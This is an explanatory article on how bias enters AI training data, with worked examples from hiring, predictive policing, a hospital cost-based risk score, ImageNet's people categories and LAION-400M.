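# Biased training data in AI: historical skew, standardisation and the loss of complexity

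## What does it mean to call training data biased or tainted?

Training data are the examples from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns, such as captioned photographs, past loan decisions, medical records and text from billions of web pages. A large collection of such examples, usually of text, is called a corpus. The people who made these records lived in societies that treated racial groups, women and speakers of different languages unequally, and the records reflect that inequality. Some groups rarely appear in them, and others appear mostly in stereotypes or in unfair decisions against them. Engineers also shape the data when they sort people into fixed categories or discard text that looks non-standard. The term "biased training data" usually covers all of these faults, but a remedy for one can be useless against another.

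### Learning from examples

Nobody can write down a complete set of rules for recognising a cat in a photograph. Machine learning avoids the problem by induction, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describe as drawing general rules from specific examples. Each example has features, the details available to the system (the pixels of a picture, the contents of a CV), and usually a label, the answer attached to it ("cat", "hired", "repaid the loan"). The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it that turns features into a guess at the label. During training, a procedure compares each guess with its label, expresses the mismatch as a number called the loss, and adjusts the model so that the average loss falls. In symbols, training looks for the function f that minimises

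average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where the x's are the features, the y's are the labels and n is the number of examples. The labels are the only standard of correctness in the formula. If a label is wrong or unjust, training pulls the model towards it all the same.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in stages. In pretraining, the model works through a huge corpus and predicts each word from the words before it. The word the author wrote serves as the label, so nobody has to label the data by hand, and the labels record how people wrote. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour with a smaller set of chosen examples and with ratings of its answers, which record what developers and raters preferred.

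### Why average error favours the majority

An average counts every example equally, so a large group influences it more than a small one. Barocas and colleagues describe internet companies that tried to block accounts with fake names. An unusual name is suspicious in a culture where most people share a small stock of names, but where many people have unique names, a common name is more likely to be fake.

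Suppose, with invented numbers, that 950 of 1,000 training accounts come from a culture where names are common and 50 from one where names are unique. The rule "flag rare names" is wrong about 19 accounts in the larger group and 30 in the smaller. Its overall error rate is 4.9%, and the opposite rule would do far worse. Training therefore produces the rule "flag rare names", even though it is wrong about 60% of the smaller group. Because the larger group has 19 times as many accounts, a change that lowers its error rate by one percentage point reduces the overall error rate even if the smaller group's error rate rises by 18 points.

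The effect depends on the groups differing in what the model has to predict. A more flexible model could learn a separate rule for each group, but with only 50 examples it may pick up random noise instead. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) analyses mathematically what happens when two groups follow different patterns. As the minority's share of the training examples shrinks, the model that minimises average error moves closer to the majority's pattern. The gap can also widen after release. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services whose users leave when the model works badly for them. If minority users leave, the next round of data contains fewer of them, and even a model that began fair can become unfair.

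Developers also often choose between finished models by average accuracy. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) article on algorithmic bias, Abeba Birhane warns that developers can overlook the minority a second time when they tune a model's settings for overall performance.

### A wrong picture of the world, or a right picture of an unjust one

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it misses the true value on average. A delivery service whose predicted arrival times are always a few hours too early has a biased estimator, though the error raises no question of justice. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell and colleagues (2018) apply this sense to data. They use "statistical bias" for a systematic mismatch between the sample and the world as it currently is, either because the sample includes the wrong people or because the measurements are inaccurate. They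 use "societal bias" or "social bias" for data that may be representative and accurate but that record objectionable social structures.

Redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to residents of Black neighbourhoods in the United States, shows the difference between societal and statistical bias. According to *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), even an accurate register of today's addresses contains societal bias, because people would live elsewhere if there had been no discrimination. The register would also have statistical bias if it missed some households more often than others.

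The same data can have statistical faults and also reflect social conditions. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of using arrests to measure crime. Racist policing makes arrests an uneven measure, which is a statistical fault. A perfect count of crimes would remove that fault but would still depend on how a society defines crime and on the conditions in which people live.

Checking data against the facts can reveal only statistical bias. Women make up about 86.8% of registered nurses in the United States, and *Picturing Perceptions* (2026) uses this figure as a benchmark for measuring bias in people and machines. If 97% of the nurses in a photo collection were women, the collection would exaggerate their share of the profession. A collection with 87% would match the benchmark, but the comparison would not explain why so few men become nurses or establish whether a model should reproduce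 the imbalance. People disagree about whether data should mirror the world at all, and more accurate counts will not resolve that disagreement.

### Four kinds of bias

There is little consensus on how to classify biases, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) offer a useful scheme that sorts problems by the step at which they enter the machine learning process. Their 2021 revision lists seven sources of harm. Four matter most here; the other three concern how developers optimise, evaluate and deploy a model.

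**Historical bias** arises, even with perfect sampling and measurement, when a model does harm by accurately reflecting the world as it is or was. In 2018, women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives, so an image search for "CEO" that matched this figure would show nineteen men for every woman. An earlier version of the framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), uses this example and adds that Google had changed its results to show more women.

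**Representation bias** occurs when the data contain too little of some part of the population and the model then works badly for that part. For example, a model trained on data from Boston may work badly in Indianapolis. Representation bias can occur even when the sample has no statistical bias. If pregnant people make up 5% of the adults in a medical dataset, the model has little data about pregnancy to learn from, even if 5% is exactly their share of the population.

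**Measurement bias** comes from proxies, the recordable quantities used in place of what one wants to know. A company might use the number of recorded errors as a proxy for the quality of its factory workers' output. If inspectors visit one factory more often, they will find more errors there, and its workers will look worse than equally skilled workers elsewhere. Managers may respond by inspecting that factory even more, which leads to more recorded errors.

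**Aggregation bias** arises when one model is used for groups for whom the same information means different things. Doctors diagnose and monitor diabetes by measuring HbA1c in the blood, and studies suggest that HbA1c levels differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes. A single rule for interpreting these levels may not be the best rule for any group, even if every group is equally represented in the data.

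The classification matters because collecting more data fixes only some of these faults. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her colleague's model rates job applicants from their CVs and marks women down. He also adds many more women, but the model doesn't improve. The medical model had lacked examples, whereas the hiring model had learned from human ratings that undervalued women. The new examples came with the same kind of ratings, so adding them changed the sample but didn't correct the measurement. Collecting more data in the usual way doesn't remove historical bias either, though Suresh and Guttag allow that deliberately over-sampling some cases may counter it.

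The categories overlap. The ratings in the hiring case count as measurement bias, since a rating is a proxy for ability, but they also reflect historical prejudice.

### Tainted examples

Solon Barocas, who studies how machines learn to discriminate, uses the more pointed term "tainted examples" for data with labels like these. His lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) list two ways training data can lead to discrimination: "skewed samples", where the data contains the wrong mix of people, and "tainted examples", where the answers are bad. A tainted example has a label that records a prejudiced or unlawful decision as if it were the correct answer. Critics of predictive policing use the term "dirty data" in a similar sense.

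Barocas and Selbst (2015) had already raised this idea in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions can learn to reject them too. If managers have given disabled employees worse reviews for equal work, a model trained on those reviews will learn that disabled people perform worse, and nothing in the records will show that the reviews were unfair.

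Developers normally test a model on records kept out of training, counting how often it gives the right answer. But the "right answers" in the test come from the same source as those in training. As Barocas notes in his slides, a model that reproduces the prejudice will therefore seem to perform well by standard methods of evaluation.

In a hypothetical case, a job requires a score of 60 on a skills test, and everyone who reaches 60 can do the work. The recruiter requires 60 from most applicants but 80 from graduates of a historically Black college. Developers train two models and test them on 200 past applicants, 100 from the historically Black college and 100 from elsewhere. One, the copying model, has learned the recruiter's double standard almost perfectly, while the other, the ability model, applies the bar of 60 to everyone.

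| Test applicants | Number | Able to do the job? | Recruiter hired (the label) | Copying model hires | Ability model hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other colleges, 60 or more | 50 | Yes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Other colleges, below 60 | 50 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Historically Black college, 80 or more | 10 | Yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Historically Black college, 60 to 79 | 40 | Yes | 0 | 2 | 40 |
| Historically Black college, below 60 | 50 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
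| **Accuracy against the recruiter's decisions** | 200 | | | **99%** | **80%** |
| **Accuracy against real ability** | 200 | | 80% | **81%** | **100%** |

The copying model scores 19 points higher on the test. The only two mistakes the test records for it involve capable applicants whom the recruiter had rejected. The employer cannot compute the bottom row because nobody found out how the rejected applicants would have done.

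Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recommend breaking accuracy down by group to find errors that an average conceals. That does not help much here, because the copying model scores 100% on applicants from other colleges and 98% on those from the historically Black college. Hiring rates differ far more, at 50 in 100 for the other colleges and 12 in 100 for the historically Black college. But the same gap could appear if fewer of that college's graduates were able to do the job, and the hiring decisions alone cannot rule that out.

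In the early 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London adopted a program to screen its applicants. It was not machine learning in the modern sense, because the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, had written the rules by hand after studying how he and his colleagues made their choices. In a 1979 trial, the program agreed with the selection panel 90 to 95% of the time. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, administrators took this as proof that it could replace human selectors. The Commission for Racial Equality later found that an applicant could lose 15 points just for having a non-European name. In *A blot on the profession*, an editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) stressed that the program had added no new bias and had only reflected what was already in the system. The trial had therefore measured how closely the program matched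 a panel that discriminated.

To correct the labels, developers would have to know what a fair recruiter would have decided, and rejected applicants may differ from accepted ones in more than race or sex. In *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas describes the difficulty as one of counterfactuals, because one needs to know how someone would have performed without discrimination. Barocas and Selbst conclude in their 2016 law review article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, that there is often no obvious way to rid historical data of the taint.

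Another option is to replace the decision with an outcome, such as sales closed instead of a manager's review. This removes the manager's prejudice but may introduce the customers' prejudice, since they can respond better to some salespeople than to others. Some outcomes are much cleaner. For instance, court records show whether a defendant appeared, though some reasons for failing to appear are more blameworthy than others.

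Whether a tainted label is a fault depends on what the model is for. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) uses the example of bank loans. A model meant to predict a bank's decisions has to include the bank's prejudices. But if the bank uses the same model to advise its loan officers, the advice will repeat those prejudices.

### Two kinds of harm

The hiring model harms people by denying them jobs. In 2017, Barocas, Kate Crawford and two colleagues proposed calling this an allocative harm, which occurs when a system denies certain people an opportunity or a resource. The missed heart attacks in women are also an allocative harm, because the women are denied medical care. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or omits a group, whether or not anyone loses a job or a loan as a result.

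Machine translation offers a plain example. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". When Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan translated English sentences about occupations into Turkish and back, the systems they tried returned stereotyped pronouns. The share of women in the occupation, together with the old habit of writing "he" when the gender is unknown, predicted the returned pronoun almost perfectly. Such translations don't deny anyone anything, but they refer to a woman in a mostly male occupation as "he".

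Researchers have studied allocative harms more than representational ones, partly because jobs and loans are easy to count, while representational harms build up slowly and are hard to define formally. One output can cause both. Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that Google searches for Black-sounding names were much more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Such an advertisement causes allocative harm if a lender sees it and turns the applicant down. Suresh and Guttag count it as a representational harm even if every lender ignores it.

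## How do records of past discrimination become training labels?

The recruiter with a double standard was an invented example, but police departments and hospitals provide real ones. Both keep records for their own purposes, such as tracking arrests or billing insurers. Nobody has a complete list of crimes or illnesses, so developers who want to predict them train models on these records instead. The arrest or bill becomes the label, and the model learns from any unfairness behind it.

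### Dirty data in police departments

Predictive policing systems use past data to forecast where crime will happen (place-based) or who will be involved in it (person-based). In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) asked what happens when police break the law while creating that data. Data miners already used "dirty data" to mean missing or wrong entries. Richardson and colleagues widened the term to include records produced by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing, including planted evidence and manipulated crime counts.

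The researchers looked for places where police developed or used a predictive system during a period of corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. An official investigation, court-monitored settlement or similar agreement had to have documented the misconduct. Thirteen US jurisdictions qualified. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to the predictive system, and in the other four the evidence was inconclusive. Because they chose places with known misconduct, these numbers don't show how common the problem is across all police departments.

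The strongest evidence came from Chicago, where police from 2012 used versions of a Strategic Subject List that scored people on their risk of becoming a victim or an offender in a shooting or homicide. Most of its variables came from arrest records, whether or not a conviction followed. Investigators found that Chicago officers had made many unlawful stops during the same years, disproportionately of Black residents. The data the city released in 2017 covered 398,684 people, including 56% of Chicago's Black men under 30. More than a third of those listed had never been arrested or been a victim of crime, yet almost 70% of that group had a high risk score. The list used arrests as features, so bad records can do harm even when they are not used as labels.

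In 2011, the US Department of Justice reported that New Orleans police had made unlawful stops and arrests for years. It found racial disparities in youth arrests too severe for crime rates alone to explain. The next year, the city signed a free contract with Palantir, a data analysis company, without key officials or the public knowing. Officials' slides listed police reports, calls for service and field interview cards among the system's sources, and Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned this data. They also noted that the system described people involved in violent or gang crime as overwhelmingly young, Black and male, the same group that police had targeted. This match is weaker evidence, because an accurate system might have produced the same description, and they acknowledge that other explanations are possible. The city cancelled the contract in 2018.

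The link between discriminatory police records and predictive software is weakest in Maricopa County, Arizona. A federal court ruled in 2013 that the Sheriff's Office had made unconstitutional, racially biased traffic stops of Latino drivers. The office had no known predictive system of its own, but four cities in the county had used or tested one. Mesa, one of the four, had access to the sheriff's records through a regional data platform and bought software from PredPol, the best-known vendor. Richardson and colleagues could not confirm whether Mesa had passed any of the sheriff's records to the company.

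The study therefore shows that tainted records were available to these systems, but secrecy prevented it from measuring how much they changed the forecasts. It also found that none of the legal agreements on reform restricted later use of data from the unlawful period, so a department could retrain its officers and still train software on their old records.

### How patrols produce their own evidence

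Old records would matter less if new ones gradually diluted them. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a simple mathematical model to show why this may not happen. Imagine two districts, A and B, with equal crime and one patrol between them. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every day follows the same steps:

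1. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. Its colour decides where the patrol goes, so a district with 60% of the records gets the patrol on 60% of days.
2. The patrol has the same chance of finding a crime in either district, say 10%.
3. If it finds one, a ball of that district's colour goes into the urn. The other district adds nothing, because no officer was there.

Suppose the urn starts with 6 red balls and 4 black ones. The next discovery has a 60% chance of being in A, which would raise A's share to 7/11, and a 40% chance of being in B, which would lower it to 6/11. On average, A's new share is

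0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 6.6/11 = 0.6

The same calculation applies at every later step, so on average A keeps 60% of both the records and the patrols, even though it has only half the crime.

Each run's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, here a bell-like curve between 0 and 1, whose shape depends only on the starting counts. With 6 balls for A and 4 for B at the start, about a quarter of runs end with B ahead. With 600 and 400, about 95% of runs end with A's share between 57% and 63%. A longer skewed history therefore makes the final share more likely to stay close to the starting one. The crime rate affects only how quickly the balls accumulate.

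Now suppose that crime is still equal but officers search people more aggressively in B, so that a patrol there records a crime on 11% of days instead of 10%. If the patrols start out evenly divided, B's share of new records is

(0.5 × 0.11) / (0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 52.4%

This raises B's share of patrols, which raises its share of the next records. B's share of new records is always slightly larger than its existing share, until that share reaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that the patrol eventually goes only to the district with the higher rate. They attribute the difference in rates to crime itself, but the result is the same when the difference comes from detection, because the urn contains only records.

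This shift can take a very long time. With rates of 10% and 11% and no deletion of old records, moving from an even split to 90:10 would typically require A's count to grow more than three-billion-fold. The process is faster when the gap is larger or when the system discards old data, as PredPol did by training only on data from a limited period. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with data from Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each round. They compared the two districts with the most recorded incidents, using public health estimates of drug use as the true rate of drug crime. If patrols had been proportional to drug use, 56.7% would have gone to the busier district. Over 1,000 simulated days, that district's share in the urn model moved towards 100%.

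The remedy is to give a discovery less weight if the patrol was likely to be there anyway. Each discovery counts as 1 divided by the probability of patrolling that district. If the patrol goes to A on 60% of days and to B on 40%, a discovery in A counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and one in B as 1/0.4, or 2.5. With equal detection, the average daily additions are

A: 0.6 × 0.10 × (1/0.6) = 0.10

B: 0.4 × 0.10 × (1/0.4) = 0.10

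The patrol probabilities cancel out, so both districts gain records at the same rate and the old skew slowly shrinks. If A starts with 600 records and B with 400, A's share falls to 50.5% once each district has gained 10,000 weighted records. Ensign and colleagues achieved the same effect by randomly discarding more of the discoveries from heavily patrolled districts. When they filtered PredPol's input this way, its simulated forecasts fluctuated around the correct split, with no change to the software.

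This correction accounts for how often patrols visit, but not for what officers do when they arrive. In the example with 10% and 11% detection, B's share of patrols settles at 52.4% under the weighted system. That is far better than 100%, but the correct share is 50%. If officers in B recorded twice as much of the same crime, B would receive two-thirds of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution might not work once recorded rates stop tracking true crime.

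### Does victim-reported crime solve the problem?

PredPol said it used only the type, place and time of crimes, and excluded drug offences and traffic citations to keep officers' discretion out of the data. It called the remaining data "victim data". Excluding those offences is a good reply to the urn model, because a burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Victims and witnesses make around 80% of crime reports and police at the scene make about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

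The mathematics also partly supports the reply. Ensign and colleagues extended the urn model to include crimes that residents report, assuming that reports match the true crime rate. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, their formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, close to the 56.7% that would match drug use. But their simulation of PredPol itself remained prone to the feedback loop even with many resident reports.

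Discriminatory policing can distort even the crime data that comes from residents' reports, because people do not report crime equally everywhere. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research in which residents' willingness to report depended strongly on whether they saw the police as just and legitimate. In Maricopa County, the Department of Justice found that a "wall of distrust" had made victims and witnesses less willing to come forward.

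Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues tested this with simulated crime in Bogotá (summarised in Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*). They generated artificial crimes, removed some according to each district's reporting rate, and gave the rest to two prediction models. Both models predicted fewer hot spots in districts with low reporting, regardless of the actual crime there. The simulation had no patrols and no feedback loop, so the missing reports alone caused the error. The harm also differs from that in the urn model, because a neighbourhood that distrusts the police may get too little protection.

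Other neighbourhoods generate too many calls. Richardson and colleagues cite a New York study of low-income communities of colour, which found that quality-of-life complaints rose most in those with the largest influx of white residents. Summonses and arrests were three times more likely there than in neighbourhoods without such an influx. Police also decide whether and how to record a call. Between 2005 and 2012, for example, the Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences. Using victim reports weakens the feedback loop, but it brings in the public's biases and still leaves officers some discretion over what is recorded.

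The size of the remaining error is hard to estimate. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares an area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas to find records worth checking. It cautions that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of how much crime is missing from the records.

Defenders of predictive policing can also cite a randomised trial by Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues, in which an algorithm chose 20 hot spots for patrols on some days and human analysts chose them on others. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. This is evidence that the software did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts did, but both could have been unfair. Semsar and colleagues add that the trial did not examine where patrols become concentrated after the software has been used for a long time.

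The comparison with human analysts still matters because a department without the software must also decide where to patrol. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with ordinary hot spot policing, which uses simpler statistics to find areas with high crime. Both methods developed bias. The predictive software was more accurate and less biased on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. When the researchers trained the models on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, some runs sent more officers to White neighbourhoods, so the Oakland result can't be used to predict which group a feedback loop will harm in another city.

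### What became of predictive policing

Many of the systems in these studies no longer exist. Chicago ended its list in 2019, after the city's inspector general criticised its unreliable scores and its use of arrests that had not led to convictions. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in spring 2020. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Santa Cruz became the first US city to ban predictive policing, in June 2020, and Oakland followed in January 2021.

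There was also little evidence that the products worked. *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), Jillian Snider's review for the R Street Institute, a think tank, describes a randomised evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no meaningful fall in property crime. Another analysis found that about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, by Geolitica (formerly PredPol) almost never matched reported crime. Snider still supports cautious use. She prefers open methods that map physical risk factors such as vacant buildings, and cites evaluations from several cities where targeted interventions at the mapped locations reduced crime.

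By July 2026, standalone predictive policing had largely receded, but police technology companies had built prediction into broader products. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, took over Geolitica's clients and now offers prediction within a larger suite. The R Street Institute also points to real-time crime centres and facial recognition, which vendors describe with terms such as "data fusion". Bundling makes it harder for outsiders to learn which records influence a decision, an obstacle Richardson and colleagues also met.

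Predictions about individuals also continue, although the European Union has banned systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling people. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed an investigation by the news site 404 Media into secretive units of the US Border Patrol. The units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass leads to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If police record only what they find in the cars the system selects, the records will lack information about other cars, just as the urn receives none from places without a patrol.

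### When cost stands in for illness

Police usually have no independent count of crime to check their records against, but hospitals hold diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used such records in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* to examine a commercial system that selected patients for a care programme. The programme gave people with complex health needs more attention from nurses and doctors.

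The system used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs the following year. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared the scores with the later health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

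At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Yet the system predicted its label, the cost of care, well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A developer who checked only the costs would have found almost no racial bias.

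The error came from treating cost as a measure of need. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Patients who needed treatment but didn't get it had lower costs, so the system underestimated their need.

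A defender could say that cost is a sensible label, since the programme exists partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this is reasonable, but they note that such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies. They trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and compared the patients each one placed in the top 3%:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top group |
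|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Even a programme interested only in savings would do better with the avoidable-cost label than with total cost, and it would reach more Black patients too. The illness label nearly doubled Black patients' share of the top group while capturing almost as much avoidable cost as the total-cost label. The researchers produced the study's most quoted figure, a rise in that share from 17.7% to 46.5%, without retraining a model. They replaced healthier White patients in the original system's top group with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill.

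Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of enrolled patients, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A trial label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The company and the researchers planned to include better labels in a future version of the product, but cost was still the usual target across the industry. Diagnoses are also an imperfect label, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have fewer recorded illnesses as well as lower bills.

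## How did racial skew enter the large image collections?

Researchers built image collections for computers to learn from, unlike police and hospital records, which were kept for other purposes. They had to decide which categories to include, where to find pictures and who would confirm the labels. In ImageNet, the most influential of these collections, prejudice affected all three decisions.

### A dictionary, search engines and paid workers

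ImageNet appeared in 2009, and its full version holds 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories. In 2012, a team from the University of Toronto used a neural network to win the annual contest based on part of it, a result that helped turn AI research towards such networks. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, a paper whose authors include creators of ImageNet, retrace its construction in three steps:

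1. The team took its categories from WordNet, a database begun at Princeton in the 1980s that groups English nouns into concepts and arranges them in a hierarchy, with "coffee table" under "table".
2. For each concept, the team collected candidate pictures from several image search engines, using related terms and translations to get more variety.
3. Only about 10% of search results were right, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. A worker saw one concept with its definition and clicked every picture that showed it. Pictures on which enough workers agreed went into the collection.

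This works well for a category such as "Burmese cat", but WordNet also contains nouns for people. ImageNet had 2,832 categories of people, which contained about 8% of its pictures. In 2009, the team removed every concept whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive", "derogatory" or "slur". Racial and sexual slurs without such a warning stayed in, as did ordinary English terms used to judge people, such as "loser" and "bad person".

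The later steps didn't filter out these categories. The team required more agreement among workers when a concept was hard to depict, but there were so many candidates that some pictures still passed. Yang and colleagues suggest that workers tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows something. Search engines also favour the most distinctive pictures. A photograph often can't show whether someone is Bahamian, but a search for "Bahamian" returns pictures of people in traditional costume, and workers confirm the label. A model trained on that category will learn to recognise the costume.

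### Reading character from a photograph

In September 2019, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, an essay about the people categories in ImageNet. They found a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser", a woman on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac" and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labelled "snob". Assistant and associate professors had separate categories, although a person's face doesn't show the difference. Crawford and Paglen compare this labelling to physiognomy, the discredited belief that facial features reveal character, which nineteenth-century criminologists used to classify people by race and supposed criminality. To demonstrate the effect, they trained a model on the people categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph and see which label it received.

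Crawford and Paglen argue that deleting offensive terms or balancing skin tones can't make such a collection neutral, because somebody still decides what the pictures mean. Their argument is convincing for the label "snob" but less so for "scuba diver", which describes something visible. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), a reply to their essay, objects that it treats datasets as alike when they differ in origin, purpose and consent. That weakens the essay's claims about training sets in general, but not its evidence about ImageNet.

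The insulting labels probably affected few working systems. The annual contest used 1,000 categories, and only three described people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Wired (2019) reported that models in research and commercial use were typically trained on this smaller set. The labels affected the people in the photographs more directly, since their pictures stayed online under them for a decade.

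Other collections also took their categories from WordNet, the dictionary ImageNet had used. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) call this the "WordNet effect" in *Large Datasets*. Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million small pictures, had a category named with a racist slur for Black people. Its curators withdrew the collection after the press covered a draft of the paper. Tencent ML-Images still contained at least 315 of the categories that ImageNet's team had judged unsafe.

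Prabhu and Birhane also found no pictures taken with the subject's consent in any of the six large collections they listed. Some builders relied on Creative Commons licences, but these cover copyright, not whether the person in the picture agreed to its use as training data. The two researchers easily identified people in ImageNet using a commercial reverse image search.

### From 2,832 categories to 158

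Yang and colleagues had begun a repair in 2018, before the essay appeared. They first had twelve graduate students from four countries check each label and flag those that were offensive or "sensitive", meaning that they could hurt someone if misapplied. "Orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" counted as sensitive, and the instructions told the students to flag anything doubtful. The 1,593 categories they flagged are therefore not all slurs.

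The researchers next checked whether a picture could show what each label described. Crowd workers rated how easily each remaining word brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). "Hobbyist" averaged 1.20 and "rock star" 4.86. The researchers recommended training only on categories that scored at least 4.

| Stage of the repair | Categories of people | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
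| Without unsafe labels | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Without labels that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge flaws in the picture test. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, although no visible feature separates daughters from other women and girls. The workers were rating how easily they could imagine a daughter, and many people can do so because they know one.

A model's accuracy also doesn't show whether a category makes sense. "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored only 2.5, yet a test model recognised its pictures 89% of the time. Many of them showed ancient artefacts instead of people, and these were easy to tell apart from modern photographs.

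The surviving categories were still racially skewed. Workers labelled the skin colour of people in 13,900 pictures from 139 categories as light, medium or dark. On average, people with dark skin made up only 6.2% of a category. The share was much higher for rappers (66.4%) and basketball players (34.5%), in line with stereotypes. It was also high for "first lady" (51.9%), but only because most of those pictures showed Michelle Obama. Removing bad labels had not corrected the search engines' choice of pictures.

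For this remaining skew, Yang and colleagues proposed an online tool that would remove pictures of over-represented groups until a category reached the mix a user wanted. It could balance skin colour in 117 categories. They decided not to publish the labels for individual pictures, because a wrong guess about someone's gender or skin colour could distress that person. But this means other researchers can't use the labels to measure how often a model fails for each group.

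In a response published by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the repair as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper problems.

### Captions instead of categories

Hand-checking limits the size of a collection, and developers soon wanted hundreds of millions of pictures. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, made this possible by learning from pictures paired with whatever text accompanied them online. One part of CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Training adjusts both parts so that the lists for a matching pair become similar. To classify a new picture, a user writes several possible captions and the model picks the closest one, so nobody has to fix the categories in advance.

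LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of web pages. The captions are alt text, the short descriptions that web authors attach to pictures. The curators used CLIP instead of paid workers to check how well each picture matched its caption, and dropped pairs with low scores.

Using captions instead of WordNet's categories removed its list of insults, but it also ruled out a repair like ImageNet's. A caption can contain any word, so there is no list of 2,832 categories to review. The CLIP filter added another source of skew, and OpenAI has not published the pictures from which CLIP learned to judge whether an image and a caption match.

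### Who appears in LAION-400M?

For several years, researchers could only estimate the collection's make-up from small samples. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in all the pictures they could still download, about 90% of the original collection. Object-detection software drew a box around every person it found. Discarding the boxes too small to judge left 199,931,986 boxes in about 107.5 million pictures.

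They then needed gender and race labels for 200 million boxes, too many for people to check by hand. For gender, three AI models that can interpret pictures labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and trained a smaller classifier on most of them. The classifier agreed with the models' labels on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing.

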